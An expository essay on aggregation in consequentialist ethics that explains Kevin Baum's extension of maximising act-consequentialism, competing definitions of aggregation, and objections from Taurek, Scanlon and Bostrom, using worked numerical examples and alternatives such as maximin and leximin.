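# Aggregative and non-aggregative consequentialism, and Kevin Baum's extension of maximising act-consequentialism

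## What does it mean for a moral theory to aggregate?

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which whether an act is right depends only on its outcome. Its best-known member, utilitarianism, measures outcomes by well-being. Most acts of any importance help some people and hurt others, so a consequentialist needs a way to evaluate the whole outcome based on what happens to each person. In aggregative theories, small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large harm to one. Non-aggregative theories rule out this kind of adding, some always and others only when the harm to the one is much larger than the benefit to each of the many.

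Kevin Baum, a philosopher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, has extended maximising act-consequentialism to situations in which several agents act and none of them controls the result alone. In a later paper, he and a colleague cite this extension as non-aggregative, but they don't use the word in its usual sense. The two senses are easy to confuse because a consequentialist theory can combine values in more than one place.

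### From outcomes to verdicts

*Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston 2014) illustrates the basic procedure with an agent who has seven possible acts, A1 to A7. Each act would produce a world, W(A1) to W(A7), and the theory ranks these worlds by the overall well-being they contain. If one world ranks highest, the act that leads to it is obligatory and the other six are wrong. If several worlds tie for highest, any of the acts that lead to them is right. On this view, a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient at the patient's request acts rightly if and only if no other act available to her would have resulted in more overall well-being. Whether she broke a law or a professional rule matters only through its effects.

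The same procedure works for values other than well-being. In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006), the philosopher Peter Vallentyne gives the general form, on which an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has more valuable consequences. Vallentyne thinks this demands too much of people, but his definition usefully leaves open what makes consequences valuable. This could be total well-being, average well-being, the degree of equality, or the extent to which people get what they deserve. It could even be the agent's own well-being alone, in which case the theory maximises without adding anything up across people. So we cannot tell whether a theory aggregates just from knowing that it maximises.

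In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) makes the separation explicit by dividing a consequentialist theory into three modules. The work is the published version of a dissertation he defended at TU Dortmund in March 2024.

- **Which consequences count.** Baum calls this the relevance stance. On the objective view, only what would actually follow from the act matters. A subjective view looks instead at what the agent believes might follow, and a "prospective" view at what a rational agent with the same history would believe. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that all the evidence favours, and the patient dies of an allergy nobody could have known about. The objective view calls the prescription wrong if a better option existed, while the prospective view can call it right.
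- **How good they are.** This is the axiology, the theory of value.
- **Which acts are right.** The criterion of rightness turns the values of outcomes into verdicts.

Baum writes about maximising objective act-consequentialism, the family of theories that combine the objective view with a requirement to maximise value. In his notation, with only the subscripts dropped, an act φ is right if and only if Val(Out(ψ)) ≤ Val(Out(φ)) for every option ψ the agent has. Out(φ) is the outcome of φ, and Val(Out(φ)) is the value of that outcome.

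 The family leaves the axiology unspecified, and its members differ there.

The axiology has two parts. The grounding part specifies what has value, such as pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. The aggregation part specifies how the value in individual lives makes up the value of an outcome. The dispute between aggregative and non-aggregative theories is largely about the second part. Two consequentialists can agree on what makes a life go well and that agents must bring about the best outcome, but still disagree about which outcome is best.

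### Times, people and possibilities

A theory may have to combine values along three dimensions.

The first is time. A life has good and bad periods, and the simplest way to get one figure for the whole life is to add up the well-being in each period: wᵢ = wᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂ + … + wᵢₜ, where wᵢₜ is the well-being of person i in period t. Baum notes that theorists who deal with an infinite future usually apply a discount factor, so that later moments count for less.

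The second dimension is people, and here the choice of formula makes a visible difference. For n people with lifetime well-being w₁ to wₙ, three common formulas are:

- Total: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- Average: (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n
- Priority-weighted sum: g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g rises with well-being but ever more slowly, so that a unit of well-being counts for more when it goes to someone who has little

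Suppose a town can adopt one of two plans, which affect only three people. If g is the square root, the figures are as follows.

| | Ana | Boris | Carla | Total | Average | Priority-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 27 | 9 | 7 |
| Plan 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22 | 7.33 | 8 |

Plan 1 has the higher total and average well-being, and Plan 2 has the higher priority-weighted sum. Two of the three people do better under Plan 2, so the plan with the most total well-being is not always the one that is better for the majority. Eggleston makes this point against the old slogan about the greatest happiness for the greatest number, arguing that a few people with a great deal at stake can outweigh many with little at stake.

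Total and average well-being rank acts the same way when the population size is fixed, because each total is divided by the same number. The rankings can differ when an act changes how many people exist. Adding a fourth person with a well-being of 4 to Plan 1 raises the total from 27 to 31 but lowers the average from 9 to 7.75. Utilitarians disagree about which of the two to maximise.

Priority weighting protects people who are badly off, but it still aggregates, because it relies on a sum. Suppose Carla could drop from 4 to 1 so that a number of people at 25 could each gain a tenth of a unit. On the plain total, 31 such people are enough to justify her loss. On the square-root formula, it takes 101. Under maximin, which depends only on the worst-off position, no number of such gains would justify her loss. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority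 for the worst off*, ask whether a theory could give the worse off some priority, short of absolute priority, without aggregating. The priority-weighted sum gives them such priority, but only by aggregating, so it does not answer the question.

The third dimension is possibilities. An act may lead to any of several outcomes, and a theory may need to combine their values into one value for the act. Baum calls this "interpossible" aggregation. The usual method is to calculate the act's expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If an act has an even chance of leading to Plan 1 or Plan 2, and each plan's value is its total, the act's expected value is 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 22 = 24.5.

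Consequentialists of every kind have traditionally aggregated over times and over people. Subjective consequentialists have also long aggregated over a third dimension, possible outcomes, by using expected value. Baum extends this third kind of aggregation to objective consequentialism, which had seemed not to need it because, if only the actual outcome counts, there is a single value and nothing to combine. He argues that this reasoning fails when the outcome also depends on what other agents have yet to do, and he proposes several supplementary rules, which he calls amendments, for such cases.

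### Four definitions that do not agree

All of this assumes that we can recognise aggregation. Philosophers have tried to define it, but their definitions classify theories differently.

Iwao Hirose's book *Moral Aggregation* contains one of the most developed attempts to define aggregation. Mendola (2015), in *Moral Aggregation*, a review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports a very broad starting point: aggregation is the combination of morally relevant factors, such as well-being, claims or reasons, into an objective value. Summing is the most familiar way to do this but not the only one. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, quote a narrower formula from Hirose, a "trade-off between benefits to a group of individuals and losses to another group". Adding up the good and bad years of one life fits the broad description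 but not the narrower one, because it involves no second group. Taken at face value, the narrower formula is still too inclusive. Maximin also settles conflicts between one group's gains and another's losses, always in favour of the worst off, so the formula would count it as aggregative and fail to draw the intended contrast with non-aggregative theories.

In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden ask whether tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off, and what follows from denying that they can. One of their conditions on rankings, Minimal Aggregation, provides a test for aggregation. It requires, roughly, that substantial gains to many better-off people can sometimes outweigh a tiny loss to the worst off. Maximin fails the test, as a non-aggregative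 rule should, and the plain total passes.

Gustafsson (2021) gives a counterexample to each approach in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*. Against Hirose, he imagines a utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total well-being and breaks ties by preferring the outcome whose best-off person is better off, then the one whose next best-off person is better off, and so on. The distributions (4, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0) both total 4, so this utilitarian prefers the first. When the totals differ, the theory adds up well-being exactly as ordinary utilitarianism does, so anyone who objects to the adding in ordinary utilitarianism should object to it here too. Yet according to Gustafsson, Hirose's account does not class any theory with this kind of strict tie-breaking order as aggregative.

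His example against Fleurbaey and Tungodden is maximax, the rule that ranks outcomes solely by how well off the best-off person is. If Ana and Boris each rise from 20 to 30 while Carla falls from 4 to 3.9, maximax ranks the new outcome higher because the top position has improved, and so it passes the test for aggregation. But it would also rank the new outcome higher if only Ana had gained, so it doesn't combine different people's benefits.

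Gustafsson argues that both accounts are mistaken because they examine how a theory ranks outcomes, while critics of aggregation such as John Taurek and T. M. Scanlon object to the reasons behind the ranking. He defines a justification as involving moral aggregation if and only if it rests, at the most basic level, on a comparison in which at least one side is an aggregate of several people's claims or well-being. Saving five people rather than one is therefore aggregative only when it is justified by such a comparison, for example that the five people's combined well-being exceeds the one person's.

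This fits the critics' complaint better than the tests on rankings do, and it handles both counterexamples correctly. However, it means that nobody can tell from a theory's verdicts alone whether the theory aggregates, and two people who agree about every case may differ in whether they aggregate. Gustafsson accepts this and even relies on it. He points out that any ranking could be given some convoluted aggregative justification, so an objection to ranking outcomes as if one had aggregated would rule out every ranking. Someone who mainly worries that one person will suffer for the sake of many small benefits may find this unsatisfying, since the verdict, not the reasoning behind it, determines what happens to that one person.

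Baum and Slavkovik, who write about how machines should make moral decisions, offer a mathematical definition. A value aggregation function takes a list of moral values and returns one overall value, subject to four conditions:

- a list with one entry keeps that entry's value;
- adding a neutral entry changes nothing;
- adding a positive entry always raises the result;
- raising an entry never lowers the result.

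Baum and Slavkovik describe the conditions as minimal and widely accepted, but the conditions are quite demanding when applied to people's well-being. They list the maximum, minimum, sum and average as typical aggregation functions in mathematics, and only the sum meets their conditions. The average breaks the third condition, as the example of the fourth person in Plan 1 showed. The maximum and minimum also break it, because adding an entry in the middle of the list changes neither.

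### The label on Baum's work, and the other Baum

In the main text of the same paper, Baum and Slavkovik say that moral aggregation need not reduce everything to a single real number, or to any quantity, so long as it yields enough structure to pick out the permissible options. In footnote 13, they cite Baum's thesis as an example of a "non-aggregative extension of maximizing act-consequentialism".

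Baum's thesis contains no theory that refuses to let many small benefits outweigh one large harm, which is what "non-aggregative" suggests in the debate about people. In a footnote to his discussion of axiology, Baum mentions attempts at non-aggregative consequentialism and sets them aside as irrelevant to his project. His one example is Gustafsson, who accepts such trade-offs, since he keeps the utilitarian verdicts and replaces only their justification. Baum describes simple summation as the favoured method for combining values across people. When he later divides his amendments into aggregative and non-aggregative ones, he classifies them by whether a rule first computes a value for the situation that an agent's act leaves to the other agents. Only some of his amendments are non-aggregative even in this sense.

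The two questions are independent. Suppose again that an act might lead to Plan 1 or to Plan 2. A cautious theorist could add across people but not across possibilities, totalling the well-being in each plan to get 27 and 22, then judging the act by the worse figure, 22. Another could judge each plan by its worst-off person, get 1 and 4, and then add across possibilities by taking the expected value at even odds, 2.5. Calling either theorist simply "non-aggregative" would ignore the adding that each of them does.

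In Baum and Slavkovik's paper, "Baum (2024)" is Kevin Baum's thesis, but "Baum (2020)" is a work by Seth Baum on social choice ethics in artificial intelligence, the idea that machines should follow the combined moral views of groups of people. Combining people's views about what to do is different from combining the benefits and harms that befall them, and the thesis is not about combining views. Baum and Slavkovik do agree with Seth Baum that designers who hand moral questions to a collective procedure must still decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

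## Why object to adding up harms and benefits across people?

Utilitarians who would save five people rather than one usually argue that we ought to do the most good and that saving five does more good than saving one. Henning points out that critics of aggregation can attack either claim. Some, such as John Taurek and Robert Nozick, deny that the good of several people can form a greater overall good. Others grant that it can in some sense, as T. M. Scanlon seems to, but deny that we must always bring about the greater good. Maximising consequentialists hold that we must, so they can avoid aggregation only by denying that five people's goods add up.

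### One person's gain does not repay another's loss

People often accept a loss now in return for a larger gain later. Someone who endures an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache comes out ahead, because the same person bears the cost and gets the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that classical utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, as if its members were a single person. Nozick made a similar complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Philosophers call this the objection from the separateness of persons. In the version that Gustafsson gives, it runs roughly as follows:

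1. A loss is legitimate only if the person who bears it receives compensation.
2. Gains to other people do not compensate that person.
3. So gains to other people cannot make the loss legitimate, however large their total.

The town in the earlier example must choose between two plans. If it picks Plan 1 rather than Plan 2, Ana gains 16 units of well-being, Boris loses 8 and Carla loses 3. The total rises by 5, but neither Boris nor Carla receives any of Ana's gain.

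Chappell (2014), in *Objections to Consequentialism*, replies that people who raise this objection confuse commensurability with fungibility. Values are commensurable if we can weigh them against each other, and fungible if one can replace another without loss, as one banknote can replace another. A parent who can protect only one of two children from an illness may protect the one who would suffer more. She has weighed the children's interests, but she does not think that one child's health replaces the other's. Similarly, a utilitarian can regard Boris's loss as one that nothing makes up for and still judge that Ana's gain matters more.

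This answers the charge that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Gustafsson also notes that Rawls's difference principle, which gives priority to the worst-off position in society, is just as indifferent as utilitarianism to who occupies which position. The first premise, about compensation, still needs an answer, but it rules out too much. If the town chooses Plan 2 instead, Ana ends up 16 units worse off than she could have been, and nobody compensates her either. Someone is left in that position whenever interests conflict, so the premise gives no special reason to reject sums. A critic can retreat to a more modest claim, which Taurek defended directly, that we should compare one person's potential loss with another's, and never with a group's total.

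### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, starts from a case by Philippa Foot. I have a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, whom Taurek calls David, needs all of it. Each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think that, special circumstances aside, I ought to save the five. Taurek disagrees:

1. A death matters because of what the person who dies loses.
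2. If the five die, none of them loses more than David would have lost, and nobody suffers all five losses.
3. So the five deaths are not a greater loss than David's death, and I have no reason to prefer preventing them.
4. If I care equally about all six, I should give each of them an equal chance, for instance by tossing a coin.

Taurek would toss a coin even to decide between saving fifty people and saving one. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would rescue five rather than one, because together the five are worth more to him. But with people, he writes, "It is the loss to the individual that matters to me". He takes the same view of pain, since minor headaches in any number of people don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

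Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, agrees that nobody has a migraine in that case but thinks this is irrelevant. People who add up suffering claim only that many small pains together may be as bad as one large pain, not that they are the same thing. Suppose I decide that fifty minor headaches over my lifetime would be worse than a single migraine. It makes sense to say that the headaches involve more suffering in total, and Parfit argues that it still makes sense when fifty people have one headache each. If suffering counted only when a single person felt all of it, we could equally require that the person feel it all at once, and then a long illness would be no worse than its worst moment.

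Parfit shows that the idea of total suffering across people makes sense. Taurek could accept this and still deny that the total matters morally. Parfit suspects that this is Taurek's real view, on which harm to one person is just as bad as equal harm to each of any number of people. He can think of no one else who holds it apart from C. S. Lewis, who wrote that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain. Being nearly alone doesn't make Taurek wrong, and someone who doesn't care about totals can keep rejecting Parfit's argument. But they would then have to toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or a million, which is hard to accept.

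Parfit sees some value in tossing a coin. When the choice is between saving one person and saving one other, a toss gives both a chance without reducing the number of lives saved. When the choice is between five people and one, a toss saves three people on average, while giving the drug to the five saves five for certain. Parfit thinks this loss of lives outweighs the value of equal chances. David is unlucky to need the whole dose, but making more depend on luck will not get rid of bad luck. Chappell suggests that anyone who wants a lottery could treat the facts about who needs how much as the result of a lottery that has already taken place.

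Taurek's second argument starts from what David himself may do. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek infers that I may give David my drug, provided I have no special duty to the five, since I may take the same interest in David's life as he does. Parfit objects that David's permission is agent-relative, meaning that it lets him give priority to his *own* life, and so does not apply to a stranger who could save the five without sacrificing anything. Taurek's principle also implies that I may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. Taurek accepts this, but most people would sooner give up the principle.

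Taurek does let numbers matter when everyone affected could have agreed in advance to a policy of saving the larger group. He imagines a coast guard captain who can save either a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or a handful of people at the south end. If the islanders own the ship together, and none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they could all agree to such a policy because it gives each of them the best chance. In the drug case, someone who might turn out to be any of the six has a five in six chance of surviving if the five get the drug, but only a one in two chance if a coin toss decides. This justification doesn't depend on five deaths being worse than one. But it fails if the southerners know that they will always be the smaller group, and Taurek thinks they could then fairly demand equal chances or a lower contribution. Parfit's solution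 to this kind of unfairness is for the larger group to pay the smaller group's share.

None of this shows that we should favour the person with the most at stake. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) compares relieving five people of a pain of x each with relieving one person of a pain of 5x. Scanlon commits himself to helping the one. Taurek does not, though we might expect it of someone who cares only about losses to individuals.

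### Jones and the football match

Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's best-known case, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, we would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. His injury will not get any worse if we wait until the match ends in an hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones now, however many people are watching.

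His reasoning draws on contractualism, the theory that morality consists of principles we can justify to each other. In the formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by principles "that no one could reasonably reject". Applied to Jones, the argument is:

1. Whether a principle is justifiable depends only on the reasons that individuals have for objecting to it and to its alternatives.
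2. The viewers therefore cannot pool their objections into one large objection.
3. Jones's objection to an hour of painful shocks is stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of football.
4. So we must rescue Jones, whatever the number of viewers.

If we simply add up the harms, enough viewers' interruptions must outweigh Jones's wait. If his wait is 100,000 times as bad as one viewer's interruption, 100,001 interruptions outweigh it, and a World Cup match has far more viewers than that.

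Most readers share Scanlon's verdict about Jones, though Bertram, writing during the 2006 tournament, joked that the case fails as an appeal to commonly held convictions. The theory behind the verdict is less secure. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) writes that it may well have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability to others. But someone who gives up the theory can keep the verdict, so defenders of aggregation still need an answer to the case.

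#### Risks we already accept

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, offers such an answer, using a harder case than Scanlon's. A vast number of people have minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Norcross argues that consequentialists should accept that, for some finite number of headaches, the killing is permissible. He adds that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives every year, and its main drawback would be inconvenience to many drivers. Yet few people think the country is morally obliged to impose that limit, or a lower one of 40 or 30.

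One possible difference is that we cannot identify the people who die because of higher speed limits. Norcross doubts that this matters. He imagines a governor who learns that a handful of people have survived a disaster in New York City. In one version, the governor has the survivors rounded up, identified by name and killed. In another, he drops a hydrogen bomb on the city, so nobody ever learns who they were. The victims' anonymity does not make the second act any better than the first.

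Norcross gives a numerical version of the argument in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998). It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since the risks would kill five people on average. It also seems better for five million people each to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for twenty-four hours, since people take risks of about this size for small conveniences. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches.

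These arguments make it hard to claim that we never trade lives for convenience, but they don't settle what to do about Jones. Drivers who run the extra risk also enjoy the faster roads, and someone who drives to a pharmacy for a headache takes the risk for their own relief. Jones, however, gets nothing from the viewers' enjoyment. A supporter of Norcross could reply that Jones, too, might have accepted a tiny risk of such an accident in exchange for a lifetime of uninterrupted football. Whether that would justify leaving him there depends on whether we should judge by people's prospects beforehand or by how they end up.

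#### From lives to headaches in small steps

Norcross's other argument does not depend on risk. One person breaking an ankle is less bad than enough people spraining theirs, and one person spraining an ankle is less bad than enough people having mild headaches. Norcross thinks that for any misfortune, there is a slightly lesser one that is worse overall if enough people suffer it. Some number of severe mutilations, for example, would be worse than one death. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), these comparisons together imply that one death is better than some finite number of mild headaches.

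A critic can break the chain by insisting that some misfortune, most obviously death, is worse than any number of lesser ones. But this would mean that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks it over believes that. He finds a break lower down the scale even less plausible.

The alternative is to give up transitivity. Norcross illustrates this with a runaway trolley whose driver can send it down one of three tracks, leading to one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then every track is worse than one of the others, and nothing the driver can do is permissible.

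Norcross also questions our intuitions about very large numbers. An example that Larry Temkin developed from one by Stuart Rachels compares two years of excruciating torture with a mild hangnail that lasts throughout a very long life. The torture seems worse however long the life is. But Norcross calculates that the example requires a life of about 32 million years. Two years is the same fraction of that life as 2.6 minutes is of an eighty-year life. Few of us can imagine either side of that comparison well enough to trust our reaction to it.

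The chain proves less about real choices than it may appear to, because it shows only that *some* finite number of headaches is worse than a death. If there are ten steps and each takes a thousand lesser harms to outweigh one greater harm, that number is 10³⁰, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Someone who accepts every step can consistently rescue Jones with a billion people watching. The chain also ranks outcomes, whereas Scanlon is talking about what we can justify to each person. Parfit himself says that non-consequentialists can reply that the urgency of people's claims does not always match the badness of outcomes.

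Chappell's answer to intuitions like the one about Jones is that they don't hold up when the choice is repeated. He mentions this only in passing, but we can apply it here by imagining 20,000 football fans who each take one turn in Jones's position. If we always rescue the person in the transmitter room, each fan avoids an hour of shocks but loses about 5,000 hours of football, or four hours a week for 24 years. Some fans would rather have had the shocks, and with enough turns nearly everyone would. A policy of always rescuing could therefore be worse for everyone, even though each rescue seemed right. But this depends on everyone having a turn. If only Jones is ever trapped, the losses stay spread over many viewers, and nobody loses close to 5,000 hours.

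### Sums in an infinite world

The last objection is technical, and someone could press it without any moral complaint about adding. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, argues as follows:

1. The world may contain infinitely many people with good lives and infinitely many with bad ones, where each life is good or bad by at least some fixed amount.
2. On aggregative theories, the value of the world is something like the sum of the values of its parts.
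3. Any human act changes the sum by a finite amount, and adding a finite amount to an infinite quantity, or taking one away, leaves it unchanged.
4. So no act makes the world better or worse than any other act would.

On this reasoning, ending world hunger and causing a famine are morally equivalent. Bostrom thought the cosmological evidence suggested that the universe is probably infinite, but if we calculate expected value in the usual way, his argument requires only a probability above zero that it is.

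When the good and the bad are both infinite, the net total is strictly undefined, and which acts are permissible depends on the exact wording of the criterion of rightness. Baum counts an act as permissible only if it is at least as good as every alternative, so no act is permissible. Every act would be permissible if the criterion required only that no alternative be better. Norcross distinguishes these two criteria when he discusses outcomes that we cannot compare.

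One of several repairs Bostrom examines, adapted from the work of Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, compares two worlds that contain the same people. One world is better than the other if we can enlarge any finite group to a point after which the group's total well-being is higher in that world, however many more people we add. Suppose that everyone in World 1 has a well-being of 2, while in World 2 one person has 3 and everyone else has 1. World 1 is better because any group of three or more people has a higher total there. When an act changes the lives of only finitely many people, and the same people exist either way, this rule gives the same answer as adding up the changes in well-being.

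It gives no answer in some other cases. Suppose well-being runs 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on without end in one world, and 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on in another. Either world can take the lead again, depending on whom we add to the group next. An act whose effects spread through an endless future could leave us with such a choice. Bostrom judges that the available repairs work only partly and have serious side effects. Some, for instance, give any chance of an infinite good absolute priority over any finite good.

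Bostrom points out that average utilitarianism and most priority-weighted measures fail in the same way as the plain total. Maximin doesn't use a sum, but it does no better. If infinitely many people are at the lowest level of well-being, lifting a thousand of them out of misery leaves the worst position exactly as bad as before. Under leximin, we go on to compare the next worst position, and the next, but each one we reach is at the same low level.

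Scanlon's comparison between Jones and a single viewer avoids the problem of infinite worlds because it never requires a value for the whole world. Nothing that happens in distant galaxies affects the strength of Jones's claim. But someone who adds up harms and benefits can also avoid the problem, by adding only the changes that an act makes. Infinite worlds are thus a problem for theories that assign a value to the world as a whole, whether or not they do so by adding.

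### How much would the objections prove?

The critics defend different conclusions. Taurek argues that numbers never count. Scanlon's case supports a weaker conclusion, that trivial harms to many people never outweigh a grave harm to one. Scanlon can consistently favour saving a million lives over saving one, and he thinks he can justify this without adding up harms, by letting the extra people break the tie between equal claims. Others accept a still weaker conclusion, that smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if they are close enough to it in severity.

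Even the intuition that trivial harms to many people cannot outweigh a serious harm to one may come from concern for the worst off. Parfit asks us to choose between saving one person with arthritis from going blind and saving any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is much the greater harm, but whoever we don't help ends up with both conditions. Someone who hesitates here did not really believe that the greater harm always comes first. They wanted to help whoever would otherwise be worst off, who in ordinary examples is usually also the person facing the greater harm. We can test the Jones case in the same way by supposing that every viewer had gone through an hour of the same shocks yesterday. If that changes our minds about interrupting the match, we were giving priority to the worst off, which is a reason to favour something like maximin rather than to ignore small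 harms as such.

Someone can also accept that numbers matter but reject simple addition. Suppose that a death has a badness of 100 and that *n* headaches together have a badness of 10*n*/(*n* + 1,000). A thousand headaches then have a badness of 5, and nine thousand have a badness of 9. More headaches are always worse, but their combined badness never reaches 10, so they can never outweigh a death. A consequentialist can adopt this function without giving up transitivity or the duty to produce the best outcome.

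The function must still reject a step in Norcross's chain, because some harm between a headache and a death must be worse than any number of slightly smaller ones. It also makes the importance of one group's pain depend on how many other people are in pain. A thousand people's headaches have a badness of 5 if nobody else has one, but add only about 0.09 if nine thousand others already do. A plain sum does not have this dependence in a finite world. As Bostrom observes, even if a hundred thousand other planets had had their own holocausts, ours would still have added just as much suffering.

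## Can a theory refuse to add up and still be consequentialist?

A consequentialist who doesn't want many small benefits to outweigh one large harm can change either the theory's axiology or its criterion of rightness. A new axiology can rank outcomes by something other than a sum, while the theory still requires people to bring about the best one. A new criterion of rightness can select acts by the complaints people would have against them, without first working out how good each outcome is. The first change leaves the theory plainly consequentialist, but it is much less clear that the second does.

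### Three rules and one example

Maximin ranks outcomes only by their worst-off position. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second-worst position, then the third-worst, and so on. Both rules compare positions rather than particular people, so the worst-off person may be Carla in one outcome and Boris in another.

Under the strongest-complaint rule, we choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest, and break ties by the next strongest complaint. In the rule's simplest form, a person's complaint against an option is how much less well-being they get under it than under the available option that is best for them. Fleurbaey and colleagues attribute this approach to Thomas Nagel and Scanlon, and measure complaints in priority-weighted well-being.

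Suppose the town with three residents must now choose among three new plans. The complaints here are plain differences in well-being.

| | Ana | Boris | Carla | Total | Worst position | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 6 (Carla) |
| Plan 4 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 19 | 4 | 3 (Carla) |
| Plan 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 4 | 4 (Ana) |

Plan 3 has the highest total. Plans 4 and 5 tie under maximin. Leximin favours Plan 5 because the second-worst position is 7 under Plan 5 and 5 under Plan 4. The strongest-complaint rule favours Plan 4 because Carla's complaint of 3 against it is weaker than Ana's complaint of 4 against Plan 5.

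None of the three rules adds up well-being across people. Maximin and leximin protect whoever is worst off, while the strongest-complaint rule protects whoever has the most to lose, who may be well off. Fleurbaey and colleagues compare an outcome in which two people have 1 and 25 with one in which they have 4 and 9. Even if we take the square roots of these numbers to give priority to the worse off, the richer person's complaint against the second outcome is 2 and the poorer person's complaint against the first is only 1, so the rule favours the richer person. The rule was designed to allow this, in order to avoid leximin's absolute priority for the worst off.

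### How priority between two people becomes leximin

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that leximin is the only complete and transitive ranking that meets four conditions:

- **Independence.** How we rank two options depends only on how people fare in those two, and not on any third option.
- **Strong Pareto.** If one option is worse for nobody and better for somebody, it is better. If everyone fares the same in both, they are equally good.
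- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who occupies which position.
- **Priority in two-person conflicts.** Suppose that a choice affects only two people, and that one of them will be worse off than the other whatever we do. Then the option that is better for the worse-off person is better, however little that person gains and however much the other loses.

Utilitarians accept the first three conditions, so the dispute is about priority in two-person conflicts. That condition says nothing about large groups, but if "better than" is transitive, it settles conflicts with large groups too. Suppose one person has 1 and three others have 10 each. We can move to a better outcome three times in a row:

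(1, 10, 10, 10) → (1.3, 3, 10, 10) → (1.6, 3, 3, 10) → (2, 3, 3, 3)

Each step helps the worst-off person at the expense of one other. By the end, the worst-off person has gained 1 unit and the others have lost a total of 21. We could impose losses on a million people in the same way by dividing the gain into a million parts. Hammond's *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) shows that this pattern is general. Under standard conditions, if choices are equitable in a certain sense whenever all but two people are indifferent, they are equitable in that sense in every case. d'Aspremont and Gevers credit Hammond with the argument behind their theorem.

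Whether comparing people one pair at a time leads to moderate conclusions depends on what we compare. If we look only at who is worse off, and not at how much each person stands to gain or lose, we get leximin, which is not moderate.

d'Aspremont and Gevers make a related point about information. Suppose we can tell who is better off than whom, but not whether Ana's gain is bigger than Boris's loss. If we also ignore the well-being of people whom a choice doesn't affect, and rule out the mirror image of leximin, which puts the best off first, then leximin is the only ranking left that satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. If we can compare gains and losses but not levels, the only ranking left is utilitarianism. Each theory thus does without information that the other needs. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we can compare people at all, it is natural to assume that we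 can compare them in both ways, so a lack of information is a poor reason to choose either theory.

### Does a rule about complaints count as consequentialist?

Leximin fits the maximising criterion. For a fixed finite population, it ranks every pair of outcomes, so a maximiser can use it in place of total welfare. It also fits a broader definition from Bykvist (2003), who argues in *Normative supervenience and consequentialism* that the defining feature of act-consequentialism is that the normative status of alternative acts depends solely on the values of their outcomes. This definition also allows theories on which an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough.

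The strongest-complaint rule has trouble with both definitions. Suppose the town learns that it can't afford Plan 3. The most Ana can now get is 10, so her complaint against Plan 5 shrinks from 4 to 2. Carla's complaint against Plan 4 is still 3. Plan 5 is now right, although Plan 4 was right before and nobody's well-being under either plan has changed. If the value of an outcome depends only on how people fare in it, Plan 4 can't have been better than Plan 5 before and worse now, so the verdict must depend on something besides the values of the outcomes.

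The rule also violates a condition called Alpha, which requires that a permissible option stay permissible when we remove some of the others. Fleurbaey and colleagues disagree about how serious this is. Two of the three think that any adequate theory must satisfy Alpha. The third points out that several familiar theories violate it. For instance, if we may choose any option of at least average value, removing some bad options raises the average and can make a permissible option impermissible.

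We could avoid this by comparing options two at a time and measuring each complaint against the other option only. But then the rule can go round in circles. Fleurbaey and colleagues give this example, again with complaints measured in square roots:

- (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), because the second person's complaint of 1 is stronger than the third person's complaint of about 0.25.
- (1, 0, 17) beats (0, 0, 25), because the first person's complaint of 1 is stronger than the third person's complaint of about 0.88.
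- (0, 0, 25) beats (1, 1, 15), because the third person's complaint is now about 1.13, and nobody else's is stronger than 1.

If all three options are available, each of them loses to another and none is permissible.

#### Building the ranking from the verdicts

*Consequentializing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a general method for turning other moral theories into consequentialist ones. We rank the outcomes of all the acts the original theory permits above the outcomes of the acts it forbids, then tell people to bring about an outcome that no alternative outranks. The new theory gives the same verdicts as the original but explains them differently.

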